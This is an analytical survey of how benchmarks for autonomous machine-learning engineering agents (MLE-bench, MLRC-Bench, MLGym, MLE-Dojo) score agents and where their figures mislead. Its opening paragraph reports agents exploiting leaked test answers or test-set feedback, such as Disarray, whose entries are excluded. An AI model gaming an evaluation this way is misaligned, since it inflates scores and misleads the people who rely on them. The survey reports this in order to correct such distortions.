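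The benchmark's maintainers list four contests whose data files reveal test answers. They are leaving the fixes for a second version so that new results stay comparable with old ones. An agent that exploits all four leaks could gain up to 5.3 percentage points. Some agents have also used feedback from the test set during their search. One of them, Disarray, reached 77.8% in February 2026. Chen and colleagues exclude such entries, as does the official leaderboard.

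Praxist's 80.0% is higher than any score in the table, but it measures something different. Li and colleagues made one sweep through the contests, running up to eight experiments at once on each, and report the highest-scoring officially graded attempt that passed their integrity review. This is a best-of-k result with a large and varying k, chosen by the official score. Partly for this reason, they don't compare it with the public leaderboard, only with their own run of Claude Code, which reached 73.3% with Claude Opus 4.8. In 2024, the general-purpose agent program OpenHands earned half as many medals as AIDE with the same model. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, now scores in the same range as systems built for these contests.

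### Lite results and smaller subsets

Many groups run only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity contests, where scores are much higher. AIBuildAI, the predecessor of AIBuildAI-2, has a medal rate of 63.1% on the full set, but *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists it at 77.3% on Lite. The same comparison lists OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.5, at 68.2% on Lite over three runs. If mistaken for a full-set result, that score would place Codex just behind ScienceFlow, but Codex would probably score much lower on all 75 contests.

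Some Lite results also accumulate medals over a long campaign. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, an agent that saves skills from earlier contests and reuses them. HASTE won medals in 17 of the 22 contests (77.3%) across several phases of work, but in only 40.9% in a single pass with no saved skills. Both figures are valid, but only the second is comparable with results from an agent that starts each contest without saved skills. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) states that its best medals are a record of the campaign, not an estimate of what the agent would do in one attempt, because its developers could see the grades between rounds of development.

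Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, report the highest medal rate but use the smallest sample. Their agent scored 85.7% on seven Lite contests, with one run each. They chose two easy, two medium and three hard contests, judging difficulty by how often earlier agents had won medals. For rival agents with several runs, they used the top of the reported range, which favors the rivals. But EurekAgent's 14-point lead amounts to one medal, since it won six out of seven and the next five agents each won five (71.4%).

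## MLRC-Bench and the share of the gap to the winning entry

MLRC-Bench also takes its human scores from finished competitions, but it measures agents against the winning entry and gives credit for partial progress. In the study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the starter baseline and the winning entry. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

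### Seven research competitions

The tasks involve text, images, video and satellite data:

| Task | Competition | Goal | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | NeurIPS 2024 | Combine specialized language models into one generalist | Accuracy and ROUGE (overlap with a reference text) |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | NeurIPS 2024 | Find the hidden phrases that make a tampered model write malicious code | Similarity to the true phrases, and how often the recovered phrases work |
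| Temporal action localization | ECCV 2024 workshop | Find when actions start and end in a video, and name them | Mean average precision |
| Rainfall prediction | NeurIPS 2023 | Forecast rain in fine detail from coarse satellite images | Critical Success Index |
| Machine unlearning | NeurIPS 2023 | Make a trained model forget part of its training data | Quality of forgetting, combined with accuracy |
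| Next product recommendation | KDD Cup 2023 | Predict a shopper's next product from those already viewed | Mean reciprocal rank |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | NeurIPS 2022 | Learn new image categories from 1 to 20 examples each | Accuracy, adjusted for guessing |

Zhang and colleagues wanted competitions that require a new method, so they excluded any where an agent could do well by searching through settings or applying a standard algorithm to a new dataset. They also excluded some problems that newer general-purpose models had largely solved. These exclusions remove tasks that would suit agents, so 9.3% is probably lower than an average over recent competitions in general would be.

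In MLRC-Bench the agent submits the method itself, whereas in MLE-bench it submits a file of predictions. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each competition's official code in a common layout, so that one command runs any method on the development or test data. The method must finish within half an hour on five of the tasks, an hour on merging and 3.5 hours on meta-learning.

### How the benchmark chooses which version to test

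An agent may write many versions of its method in one attempt. The benchmark saves the code after every edit and records the score each time the agent runs a version on the development data. When the attempt ends, the benchmark runs the version with the best development score on the test data. If three versions score 0.62, 0.68 and 0.66 in development, the benchmark tests the one that scored 0.68, even if another would have done better on the test data.

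This is standard practice in machine learning, and it works well when the development data resemble the test data. On some of these tasks they differ a lot. In the unlearning task, the agent develops its method on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the test uses photographs of faces sorted by age group. In the backdoor task, the development model has five known trigger phrases, and the test models have dozens of secret ones. The shift is milder in the rainfall task, where the training and development data are from 2019 and the test data are from the same region in 2020.

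### Where the two anchors come from

Both anchors are test scores, one for the starter code's simple method and one for the top human entry. Where possible, Zhang and colleagues use the competition's original test set, either on their own machines or through the competition's website. For example, the code for the unlearning task still submits results to Kaggle. On that task, the baseline scores 0.0609 and the winning entry 0.0985, according to the documentation for a later version of the benchmark.

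For competitions whose original test set couldn't be used, MLRC-Bench divides the development data into new development and test sets. It then runs the top human solution on the new test set, if the code is available. The paper doesn't list the tasks this applies to or explain what was done when the winner's code was missing.

Rerunning the winning solution keeps the two anchors comparable. In the invented task from earlier, the baseline scored 0.60, the human 0.80 and the agent 0.65, so the agent closed 25% of the gap. Suppose a new test set is easier and raises every score by 0.05. If all three scores are measured on the new set, the result is still 25%. If the human score stayed at the old 0.80, the result would be 0.05 out of 0.15, or 33%. MLE-bench risks this distortion because it compares scores on its rebuilt test sets with the original leaderboards.

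### The conditions behind the 9.3%

All five models ran in MLAB, a general-purpose agent program in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking an action, such as reading a file, editing a script or running one. Each attempt could take up to 50 steps and five hours, except on rainfall prediction, where the limits were 100 steps and ten hours because the baseline takes longer to train. Each attempt used a single GPU, with 48 GB of memory for merging, backdoor recovery and rainfall prediction, and 16 GB for the other four tasks.

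Each model made eight attempts at each task, using up to 40 hours of agent time in total (80 for rainfall), and Zhang and colleagues report the best attempt. They use the development data to select a version within each attempt, but the test results to select the best attempt. As with the eight-attempt figure on MLE-bench, a user without the test results could not make that second selection, so the published scores are an upper limit.

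The choice of agent program, by contrast, may have lowered the scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't use AIDE, the tree-search program that did best on MLE-bench in 2024, because it produces single-file solutions and MLRC-Bench requires work across a larger codebase. AIDE's lead over the general-purpose OpenHands on MLE-bench suggests that a more specialized program might have raised scores on MLRC-Bench too.

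### Results by task

The table gives the percentage of the gap that each model closed in its best attempt:

| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| LLM merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
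| Next product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Temporal action localization | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **Average** | **9.3** | **6.3** | **5.4** | **4.2** | **−5.2** |

Gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap across seven tasks. It closed 43.1% on the rainfall task, which contributed 6.2 points to that average, and almost nothing on several others. The 9.3% figure therefore doesn't describe how much of the gap any model typically closes on a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest average, although it had the best score or tied for it on four of the seven tasks.

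Agents came closest to the winner on rainfall prediction, where GPT-4o did even better than Gemini. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well because similar solutions are easy to find online, including variants of U-Net, a widely used neural network design that turns one image into another. If they are right, agents scored highest on a task where a familiar method works well, although the benchmark is meant to require new methods. Agents also had twice as many steps and hours on this task, which may have helped.

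The baseline for backdoor trigger recovery was weak. The starter code uses GCG, a method that searches for a phrase by repeatedly swapping pieces of text and keeping the changes that help. Its predictions on this task were close to random, so almost any method that found information about the triggers would score well above zero. All five models beat it by a clear margin, and Claude closed 39.9% of the gap. That score is evidence that Claude's method worked, but it would have been lower against a competent baseline.

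Claude's score of −94.7% on machine unlearning is so low partly because the baseline and top human scores are only 0.0376 apart. Claude's method must have had a raw score of about 0.025, which is still poor, at less than half the baseline's 0.061. The task contributes −13.5 points to Claude's average over the seven tasks.

Claude's method first trained the model to do worse on the data it was supposed to forget, then trained it on the remaining data to restore its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that separating these stages was the mistake, because the second stage can't adjust for the effects of the first. They suggest pursuing both aims at every training step. The change from development photographs to test faces probably contributed as well. At least one of Claude's eight attempts beat the baseline on the photographs, but none beat it on the faces.

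The results near zero are harder to interpret. Four models have exactly the same score on meta-learning, perhaps because their best attempts produced equivalent code. On product recommendation and action localization, no model closed more than 3% of the gap. The published table gives no margins of error, so the order of the models on those tasks may be due to chance.

### Good ideas did not close the gap

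Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents fell short because they lacked good ideas. When they gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports, its average score fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, and its score on the rainfall task fell from 47.5% to 12.3%. When the ideas came from an AI system that used OpenAI's o1 to read the literature and propose methods, the average rose to 7.1%. If a shortage of ideas had been the main problem, the competitors' ideas should have closed much more of the gap.

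Judging by their logs, the agents had trouble turning ideas into working code. Across 56 attempts by Gemini-exp-1206, 11.5% of all steps failed because the model gave a tool the wrong arguments. The model fixed only 17.2% of the errors it hit when running code, according to labels assigned by GPT-4o-mini. It spent very few steps analyzing the problem or thinking of methods, and it sometimes submitted before using all its steps. More revision didn't reliably help. As the models kept editing, their code grew longer and slower, and most models stopped improving after a few rounds.

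In the LLM merging task, the baseline merges two models by averaging each pair of corresponding weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The agent running o3-mini used the median instead and scored slightly below the baseline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medians vary more than means when there are few models to merge. A simpler explanation is a detail in the agent's code. The median of two numbers equals their mean, but the PyTorch function the agent used returns the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The merge therefore took the smaller weight from every pair, rather than the median the agent described.

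### Eight capability levels

Alongside the percentages, Zhang and colleagues sort attempts into eight levels:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| L1 | No valid output on either development or test data |
| L2 | Works on development data, but produces no valid test result |
| L3 | Valid results, but below the baseline throughout |
| L4 | Beats the baseline in development, but not on the test |
| L5 | Closes less than 5% of the gap on the test |
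| L6 | Closes 5% to 50% |
| L7 | Closes 50% to 100% |
| L8 | Beats the top human entry with a method that is also novel |

The lower levels distinguish between failures that would all count the same in a medal rate. An agent that never gets its code to run scores L1, while one whose method works in development but not on the test scores L4. The best unlearning attempts by Claude and GPT-4o both scored L4.

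No agent reached L7 on any task. GPT-4o came closest, closing 47.5% of the gap on rainfall. Every model reached L6 on both rainfall and backdoor recovery. Gemini and Llama also reached L6 on unlearning, where they closed 5.6% and 6.2% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues show this in their table of levels, but they write that agents couldn't get past L5 on any task other than rainfall and backdoor recovery.

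Levels also discard much of the information in the percentages. L6 covers both o3-mini's 6.2% on backdoor recovery and Claude's 39.9%. Claude and GPT-4o have the same level as each other on each of the seven tasks, even though their averages are −5.2% and 5.4%. Near a boundary, a tiny difference can change the level. Gemini and Claude both score 5.0% on LLM merging after rounding but are at L5, so their unrounded scores must be just under the boundary.

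L8 also requires a new idea, so an agent that beat the winner by tuning a known method would not qualify. Checking for one would need a reliable way to judge novelty. Zhang and colleagues had o1 rate the innovativeness of the agents' methods from 1 to 5, and the ratings had almost no correlation with test performance (−0.06). They conclude that a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for measured results. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of such benchmarks, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because an original method can perform badly. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether o1 can recognize the kind of novelty that L8 requires.

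### Five percent as the mark of success

When Zhang and colleagues study repeated attempts, they count an attempt as a success if it closes at least 5% of the gap, which is the line between L5 and L6. They then measure the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. MLE-bench makes the same kind of calculation for medals, but with a far higher bar. On unlearning, an agent would pass by raising the score from 0.0609 to about 0.0627.

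The low bar let the researchers compare different ways of using the attempts. If a pass had meant matching the winner, every one of these agents would have failed every task. The drawback is that an agent can "succeed" with an improvement one-twentieth as large as the winner's.

Human ideas look better by this measure than they do in the averages. Zhang and colleagues found that good ideas, especially human ones, raised GPT-4o's chance of success over several attempts. The levels show how this can happen while the average score falls. GPT-4o reached L6 on two tasks without outside ideas and on three with human ideas, because its unlearning score rose from −18.0% to 6.8%. Its rainfall score dropped sharply but stayed above the 5% pass mark, so the drop didn't reduce the number of tasks at L6.

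MLRC-Bench also compares ways of dividing eight attempts among ideas. Eight attempts at one idea, four at each of two, and two at each of four gave similar chances of success. The paper's explanation is that once an agent has one good idea, further attempts add little, however they are divided.

### No published results for 2026 models

There appear to be no published MLRC-Bench results for any model released in 2026. The version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 still gives 9.3% as the best result. In August 2025, the result files on their leaderboard were about three months old. As of June 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for the benchmark listed seven agents, the same number as in the paper (five models and two versions of GPT-4o with outside ideas).

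The 9.3% therefore describes models from about two years ago. Medal rates on MLE-bench have more than quadrupled since 2024, and newer coding agents are much better at handling many of the failures in the MLRC-Bench logs, such as wrong tool arguments and unfixed errors. Current models would probably close much more of the gap, but the MLE-bench results aren't enough to estimate how much more, because Kaggle contests rarely require a new method.

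The only later run that seems to be public used GPT-4o again. It comes from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run AI tests hosted by the UK government, which includes its own version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Compared with the original study, GPT-4o did worse on three of the six tasks it was run on, better on two and the same on one:

| Task | GPT-4o, original study | GPT-4o, Inspect Evals |
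|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | −0.3 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | −3.4 |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Temporal action localization | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | Not run |

The tests behind the two columns differ. The Inspect Evals version tests the last method the agent ran rather than the one with the best development score. It also uses a newer model to help edit the code, because the original model is no longer available. Its developer reports the best results without saying how many attempts there were, and suggests that some of the original successes may have been lucky runs out of eight. The fall from 10.4% to −0.3% on backdoor recovery would fit that explanation.

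A 2026 model's average on the Inspect Evals version is not directly comparable with 9.3%. The default average leaves out rainfall and unlearning, which have the highest and lowest scores, respectively, in the original table. The rainfall data were unavailable when the developer wrote the code, and someone has to submit the unlearning results to Kaggle by hand. The Inspect Evals version also gives a failed run a score of 0, the same as the baseline, so an agent whose code crashes outscores one whose working method does slightly worse than the baseline.

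## MLGym and closeness to the best agent in the comparison

MLGym scores each agent against the best agent tested on the same task, not against a human solution, and uses the starter baseline only as a pass mark. If the best agent reaches 0.895 accuracy on an image task, it gets full marks, whether a human expert would have reached 0.90 or 0.99.

This fits MLGym's modest aim of testing whether agents can improve on a baseline that isn't the best known method. Nathani and colleagues, who released MLGym in February 2025, call this level 1 on a six-level scale of research ability, which runs from reproducing a published result (level 0) to pursuing a research agenda over years (level 5). They found that the models of the time could usually beat the baseline, mostly by finding better training settings, but came up with no new methods.

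### Thirteen tasks

The table gives each task's baseline and the best score that any of five models reached:

| Task | Raw score | Baseline | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (classify photographs) | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fashion MNIST (classify clothing) | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| MS-COCO (write image captions) | BLEU (overlap with human captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
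| MNLI (judge whether one sentence follows from another) | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Language modeling | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | o1-preview |
| House prices | R² | 0.880 | 0.931 | o1-preview |
| Breakout | Average score | 48.8 | 71.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Mountain Car | Average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | o1-preview |
| MetaMaze | Average return | 15.7 | 48.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
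| 3-SAT | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.16 | 13.65 | o1-preview |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Battle of the Sexes | Average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 | o1-preview |
| Colonel Blotto | Average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

In Breakout, Mountain Car and MetaMaze, the agent improves code that trains a player by trial and error. In 3-SAT, it speeds up a solver for logic puzzles by rewriting the rule that picks which variable to try next. The last three tasks are games from game theory. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. The agent writes a strategy against a fixed opponent whose code it can read.

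All five models ran in the same agent program, with up to 50 steps per run and four runs per task. A limit of 30 or 40 minutes on each training command keeps agents from simply training bigger models. The agent can check its score on the test set any number of times during a run, unlike in MLE-bench and MLRC-Bench. It can therefore tune its solution to the test set, so some of these scores are probably higher than the same solutions would get on fresh data.

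### Why Nathani and colleagues rejected averages and ranks

Mountain Car's scores ranged from −216 to 96, so in a plain average they would outweigh any difference in accuracy on other tasks. Average ranks avoid this problem but penalize agents for ties and near-ties. In Battle of the Sexes, o1-preview scored 1.444, Gemini 1.443 and Claude 1.442. All three had essentially solved the task, but a ranking would place Claude third. An average of ranks would count this the same as Claude's third place on Mountain Car, where it scored 36.3 and the top two agents scored 96.3 and 92.5.

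Nathani and colleagues instead used performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002 to compare optimization software. The organizers of a 2022 automated machine learning contest had already reduced these profiles to a single number, the area under the performance profile (AUP).

### From ratios to AUP

The first step is a performance ratio for each agent on each task, which shows how many times worse the agent did than the best one:

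r = best agent's score / this agent's score, if higher is better

r = this agent's score / best agent's score, if lower is better

The best agent has a ratio of 1. On 3-SAT, Claude's solver took 15.73 seconds and o1-preview's took 13.65, so Claude's ratio is 1.15.

The second step is the performance profile, a curve that rises as the standard gets looser:

ρ(τ) = share of tasks on which log₁₀(r) ≤ τ

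At τ = 0, the curve gives the share of tasks on which the agent was best. For o1-preview, that is five of 13, or 38%. At τ = 0.097, the curve includes every task where the ratio was at most 1.25, which raises o1-preview's share to 85%. The curve reaches 100% at the agent's worst ratio.

The last step is to measure the area under this curve, from τ = 0 to some upper limit L. A task starts to count once τ reaches its log ratio and keeps counting until L, so it adds L − log₁₀(r), divided by the number of tasks. Adding up all the tasks gives

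AUP = L − mean of log₁₀(r)

AUP is therefore a constant minus the agent's average log ratio, so it can be calculated without the curve. Reversing the logarithm turns the average log ratio into the geometric mean of the ratios. By that average, o1-preview's results were 1.12 times worse than the best agent's, and GPT-4o's were 1.58 times worse.

The formula printed in the MLGym paper integrates from 1, instead of 0, to 1.127, the largest log ratio of any agent on any task. The area between those limits could be at most 0.127, but every published AUP is at least 1.000. Integrating from 0 to about 1.2 reproduces all ten published AUPs from the raw scores to within about 0.001. Anyone adding a new agent to the published table should therefore check the limits in MLGym's code first.

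The 1 may be left over from a version without logarithms, since taking the logarithm of the ratio changes the best possible value from 1 to 0. Evaluma's software documentation page *Performance Profiles* describes profiles with plain ratios, where the best possible value is 1 and a threshold of 1.2 includes every model within 20% of the best.

### How the baseline works as a pass mark

An agent that produces no valid solution or doesn't beat the baseline gets 1.05 times the baseline's ratio. On Mountain Car, the best agent scored 96.3 and the baseline 33.8, so the baseline's ratio is 2.85 and a failing agent's is 2.99. Llama scored 18.7 and GPT-4o scored −215.8, and both get 2.99. A rule like this is necessary because GPT-4o's own ratio would be negative, and a negative number has no logarithm.

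The rule also gives very little credit for beating the baseline. Claude scored 36.3 on Mountain Car, which just beat the baseline and gave it a ratio of 2.65. Its advantage over GPT-4o on that task adds only 0.004 to its AUP.

Failure lowers an agent's AUP least on tasks where the best agent barely improved on the baseline. On MS-COCO, o1-preview's captions scored 0.135, less than half the baseline's 0.279, but its ratio is only 1.12. Llama produced no valid solution for language modeling and gets 1.24. On Colonel Blotto, GPT-4o turned a losing strategy into one that wins slightly more than it loses, raising the average reward from −0.248 to 0.047, but its ratio is 12.3 because Claude reached 0.576. GPT-4o therefore loses far more AUP for a modest success on Blotto than Llama does for producing no valid solution in language modeling.

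### Ratios depend on how the metric is written

On CIFAR-10, Claude had an accuracy of 0.895 and o1-preview had 0.857, so o1-preview's ratio is 1.04. The corresponding error rates are 0.105 and 0.143, which give a ratio of 1.36. The ratio changes because it depends on where the metric's zero is, while the gap closed is the same with both metrics.

If the three classification tasks (CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and MNLI) used error rate instead of accuracy, Claude would take first place from o1-preview with exactly the same results. Claude's AUP would hardly change, at 1.141, while o1-preview's would drop from 1.150 to 1.129. Both metrics are valid, but error rate highlights differences between strong classifiers that look nearly equal on accuracy.

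Metrics that can be negative cause more trouble. Blotto's baseline is −0.248, so the penalty for failing would be 1.05 × (0.576 / −0.248), or −2.44, which has no real logarithm. No model received this penalty because all five beat the baseline. But an agent with an average reward of −0.1 would also beat the baseline and still have a negative ratio, and an average reward of 0 would require dividing by zero.

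Scores just above zero are valid but produce huge ratios. Blotto accounts for 57% of o1-preview's total log ratio over the 13 tasks and 47% of Llama's. Adding 1 to every reward would not change how well the strategies play, but it would reduce GPT-4o's ratio from 12.3 to 1.5 and put Gemini ahead of Claude in the overall ranking.

### Results for five models

Nathani and colleagues report two AUPs for each model. One uses the best score the agent saw at any point in its four runs, and the other uses the best of its four final submissions. The middle columns of the table refer to the best attempts:

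| Model | Tasks where it was best | Tasks with a ratio of 1.25 or less | Largest ratio | AUP, best attempts | AUP, final submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 5 | 11 | 2.3 | 1.150 | 1.176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 11 | 2.7 | 1.142 | 1.135 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 11 | 2.3 | 1.140 | 1.125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 9 | 13.4 | 1.015 | 1.039 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 | 12.3 | 1.000 | 1.029 |

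The models fall into two groups, with three close together at the top and two well behind. The order within each group is much less certain. Small changes to the metrics can reverse it, as the error-rate example shows, and the paper reports no margins of error for the AUPs. The paper also ranks the models on 11 of the 13 tasks by Borda count, which awards points for each placing. That ranking puts Gemini ahead of Claude, although Claude's AUP is 0.002 higher.

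Taking the best of four runs hides unreliable behavior. Claude's runs often produced no valid solution, but this barely affects its AUP because one good run per task is enough.

o1-preview, Llama and GPT-4o have higher AUPs for final submissions than for best attempts, even though a model's best submission can't beat its best attempt. The cause is again Blotto. During one run, Claude found a strategy worth 0.576, but the best one it submitted scored only 0.228. That left o1-preview's 0.247 as the best submission by any model. Although this was slightly below o1-preview's best attempt of 0.248, the model's ratio improved from 2.32 to 1, which alone adds 0.028 to its AUP. Llama and GPT-4o also gained because the top score they were compared with fell.

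Nathani and colleagues present the submission AUP as a sign of whether a model reliably submits its best work. Comparing a model's attempt and submission AUPs doesn't test this well, because the difference also depends on whether the other models submitted their best work. The raw scores are clearer. On Blotto, Claude's submission earned less than half the reward of its best attempt, while o1-preview lost almost nothing.

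Percentages of AUP are also hard to interpret, because every AUP includes the same constant of about 1.2, which makes the percentages high. GPT-4o achieves 87% of o1-preview's AUP, even though its results were on average 1.4 times worse. The paper recommends Gemini as the best value because it is much cheaper than o1-preview and achieves 99% of its AUP. Gemini's results were close to o1-preview's, about 2% worse on average, but the 99% figure isn't good evidence of that.

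### How a new agent changes everyone's score

An agent's AUP can change even if the agent doesn't, because each ratio uses the best score in the comparison. Without Claude, the best scores on five tasks would have been lower, and each of the other four models would have gained about 0.042 if the upper limit had stayed the same. o1-preview, for example, would have scored 1.191 instead of 1.150. Adding a strong agent lowers the AUP of every agent it beats. Adding a very weak one can raise every agent's AUP, since the largest log ratio is supposed to set the upper limit.

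But the existing agents stay in the same order. If a new agent doubles the best score on a task, every other agent's ratio on that task doubles, including the penalty for failing, so their AUPs all fall by the same amount. The difference between two agents' AUPs therefore depends only on their own raw scores and the baselines.

AUP works better for ranking agents within one study than for tracking progress over time. All five models in the original study date from 2024. If a 2026 model scored 1.15 against other 2026 models, it could be far better than o1-preview, but the two AUPs would not show it. Comparing the two models would require recalculating both AUPs from the raw scores.

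### Later uses of AUP

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) adopted AUP for a benchmark built from more than 200 Kaggle contests, 50 of which are used for evaluation. It changed the penalty for failing, so that an agent without a valid solution gets a score based on the worst valid result in the comparison instead of on a baseline. Adding a new agent can therefore change the order of the others, which the baseline penalty prevented. If the new agent has a terrible but valid result on some task, the penalty rises for agents that failed there, and they can drop below agents that didn't.

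MLE-Dojo reports AUP alongside two other measures: HumanRank, the share of human competitors an agent beats, and Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons between agents. On the ten contests with tabular data, the measures disagree sharply about one model:

| Model | AUP | HumanRank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.798 | 42.6% | 1150 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.787 | 37.5% | 1139 |
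| GPT-4o mini | 0.724 | 15.4% | 839 |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 19.0% | 861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.678 | 38.1% | 1053 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest AUP of the eight models in the study, but the second-highest HumanRank and the third-highest Elo. One or two very large ratios could explain this. AUP has no cap on how much a single bad result can lower the score, whereas an agent can't rank below last place on a leaderboard.

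AUPs from different groups of tasks aren't comparable either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUP is 0.798 on tabular contests and 1.915 on computer vision, but it beats about 43% of human competitors in both. The upper limit depends on the worst ratio in each group, so the higher AUP probably reflects a wider spread among the agents rather than better performance by Gemini.

Researchers were still using AUP on MLGym itself in 2026, now to measure the effect of training. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on examples of agents working through automatically generated research tasks. They report AUP gains of 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model's AUP rose from 0.892 to 0.973. If they used MLGym's formula, that model's ratios were about 17% lower on average after training. This describes the improvement more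 clearly, because the percentage gain in AUP depends on the upper limit. With a limit 0.5 higher, the same improvement would have been a gain of 5.8% instead of 9.1%.

A second experiment, with training examples from a different model, suggests that the upper limit does move. Cai and colleagues tested each model with three random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run:

| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
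|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.71 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 1.74 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

All four models score far higher with the first seed than with the second. If the upper limit were fixed, a drop of about 1 would mean that all four had become roughly ten times worse relative to the best agent. More likely, the worst ratio in the comparison was much larger for the first seed, which raised the upper limit. The untrained Qwen3-8B averages 1.02 here, compared with 0.89 in the first experiment, although both used the same three seeds. Changes in the limit therefore probably explain more of that model's reported standard deviation of 0.40 than inconsistent performance does.

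## Percentile rank among human teams

MLE-Dojo reports HumanRank alongside AUP. HumanRank is the share of human teams on a Kaggle leaderboard that an agent beats. MLE-bench uses the same leaderboards to set its medal thresholds, but under HumanRank, an agent one place below the bronze threshold scores almost as high as one that just reaches it.

### From leaderboard position to score

The formula is

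HumanRank = 1 − p / N

where p is the agent's position and N is the number of entries on the leaderboard. An agent that places 300th out of 1,200 scores 0.75, although it wins no medal, because bronze in a contest of that size requires 120th place. Qiang and colleagues calculate the score separately on Kaggle's public and private leaderboards and average the two. If the agent places 360th on the other leaderboard, it scores 0.70 there and 0.725 overall.

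HumanRank is also meant to serve as a reward for training agents. A medal-based reward would be zero for almost every attempt by a weak agent, even while its solutions improved. HumanRank rises whenever the agent passes another team, but a better score that passes nobody leaves it unchanged, and an agent already in first place can't raise it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models in the study, beat 62% of human competitors on the Lite contests but only 38% on the language contests. GPT-4o mini beat 21% on Lite and 10% on vision. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the better of two runs and the agents saw their score after every submission.

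Later papers use the same idea with small variations. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports HumanRank alongside medal rates. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) uses (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is the agent's rank, so that first place scores 100% and last place 0%. For 300th place out of 1,200, this differs from the earlier formula by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a contest with 50 teams, the winner gets 98% under the earlier formula and 100% under *AIRA2*'s.

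### How few contests decide a medal count

*MLE-World* gives the most detailed argument for percentiles. It trains a small model to predict a program's output without running it, and compares plain AIDE with five versions that use these predictions to choose or combine candidate programs. The six agents each ran three times on each of 17 Lite contests, producing 306 final submissions.

Agents won no gold medals in 12 of the 17 contests, and no medals at all in nine. Of the 31 golds, 17 came from the insult-detection contest, which had only 50 teams. All but one of the 18 submissions to that contest won gold, so it raised every agent's gold rate by four to six percentage points and showed almost no difference between them.

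Percentiles separated the agents even in contests where they won few or no medals. In a contest about converting written English into its spoken form, the six agents' averages ranged from the 3rd to the 54th percentile, but only one submission won a medal.

The contest on finding cactuses in aerial photographs shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. Of its 1,221 teams, 150 share a perfect AUC of 1.0. Bronze goes to roughly the top 122 teams, so all three medals require a perfect score. A submission that scores 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile but wins no medal.

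A perfect score also ranks at the 87.7th percentile, because *MLE-World* counts only the teams a submission beats, and a perfect score doesn't beat the 150 teams it ties with. The two nearly identical submissions therefore get the same percentile, although the medal table gives one gold and the other nothing. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) handles ties differently, giving 100 to any submission that matches the best score, which would put the two 12 points apart.

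The choice of measure also changes which agent looks best:

| Agent | Golds | Medals of any kind | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AIDE | 6 | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 6 | 39.5 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 5 | 41.1 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 6 | 45.1 |
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |

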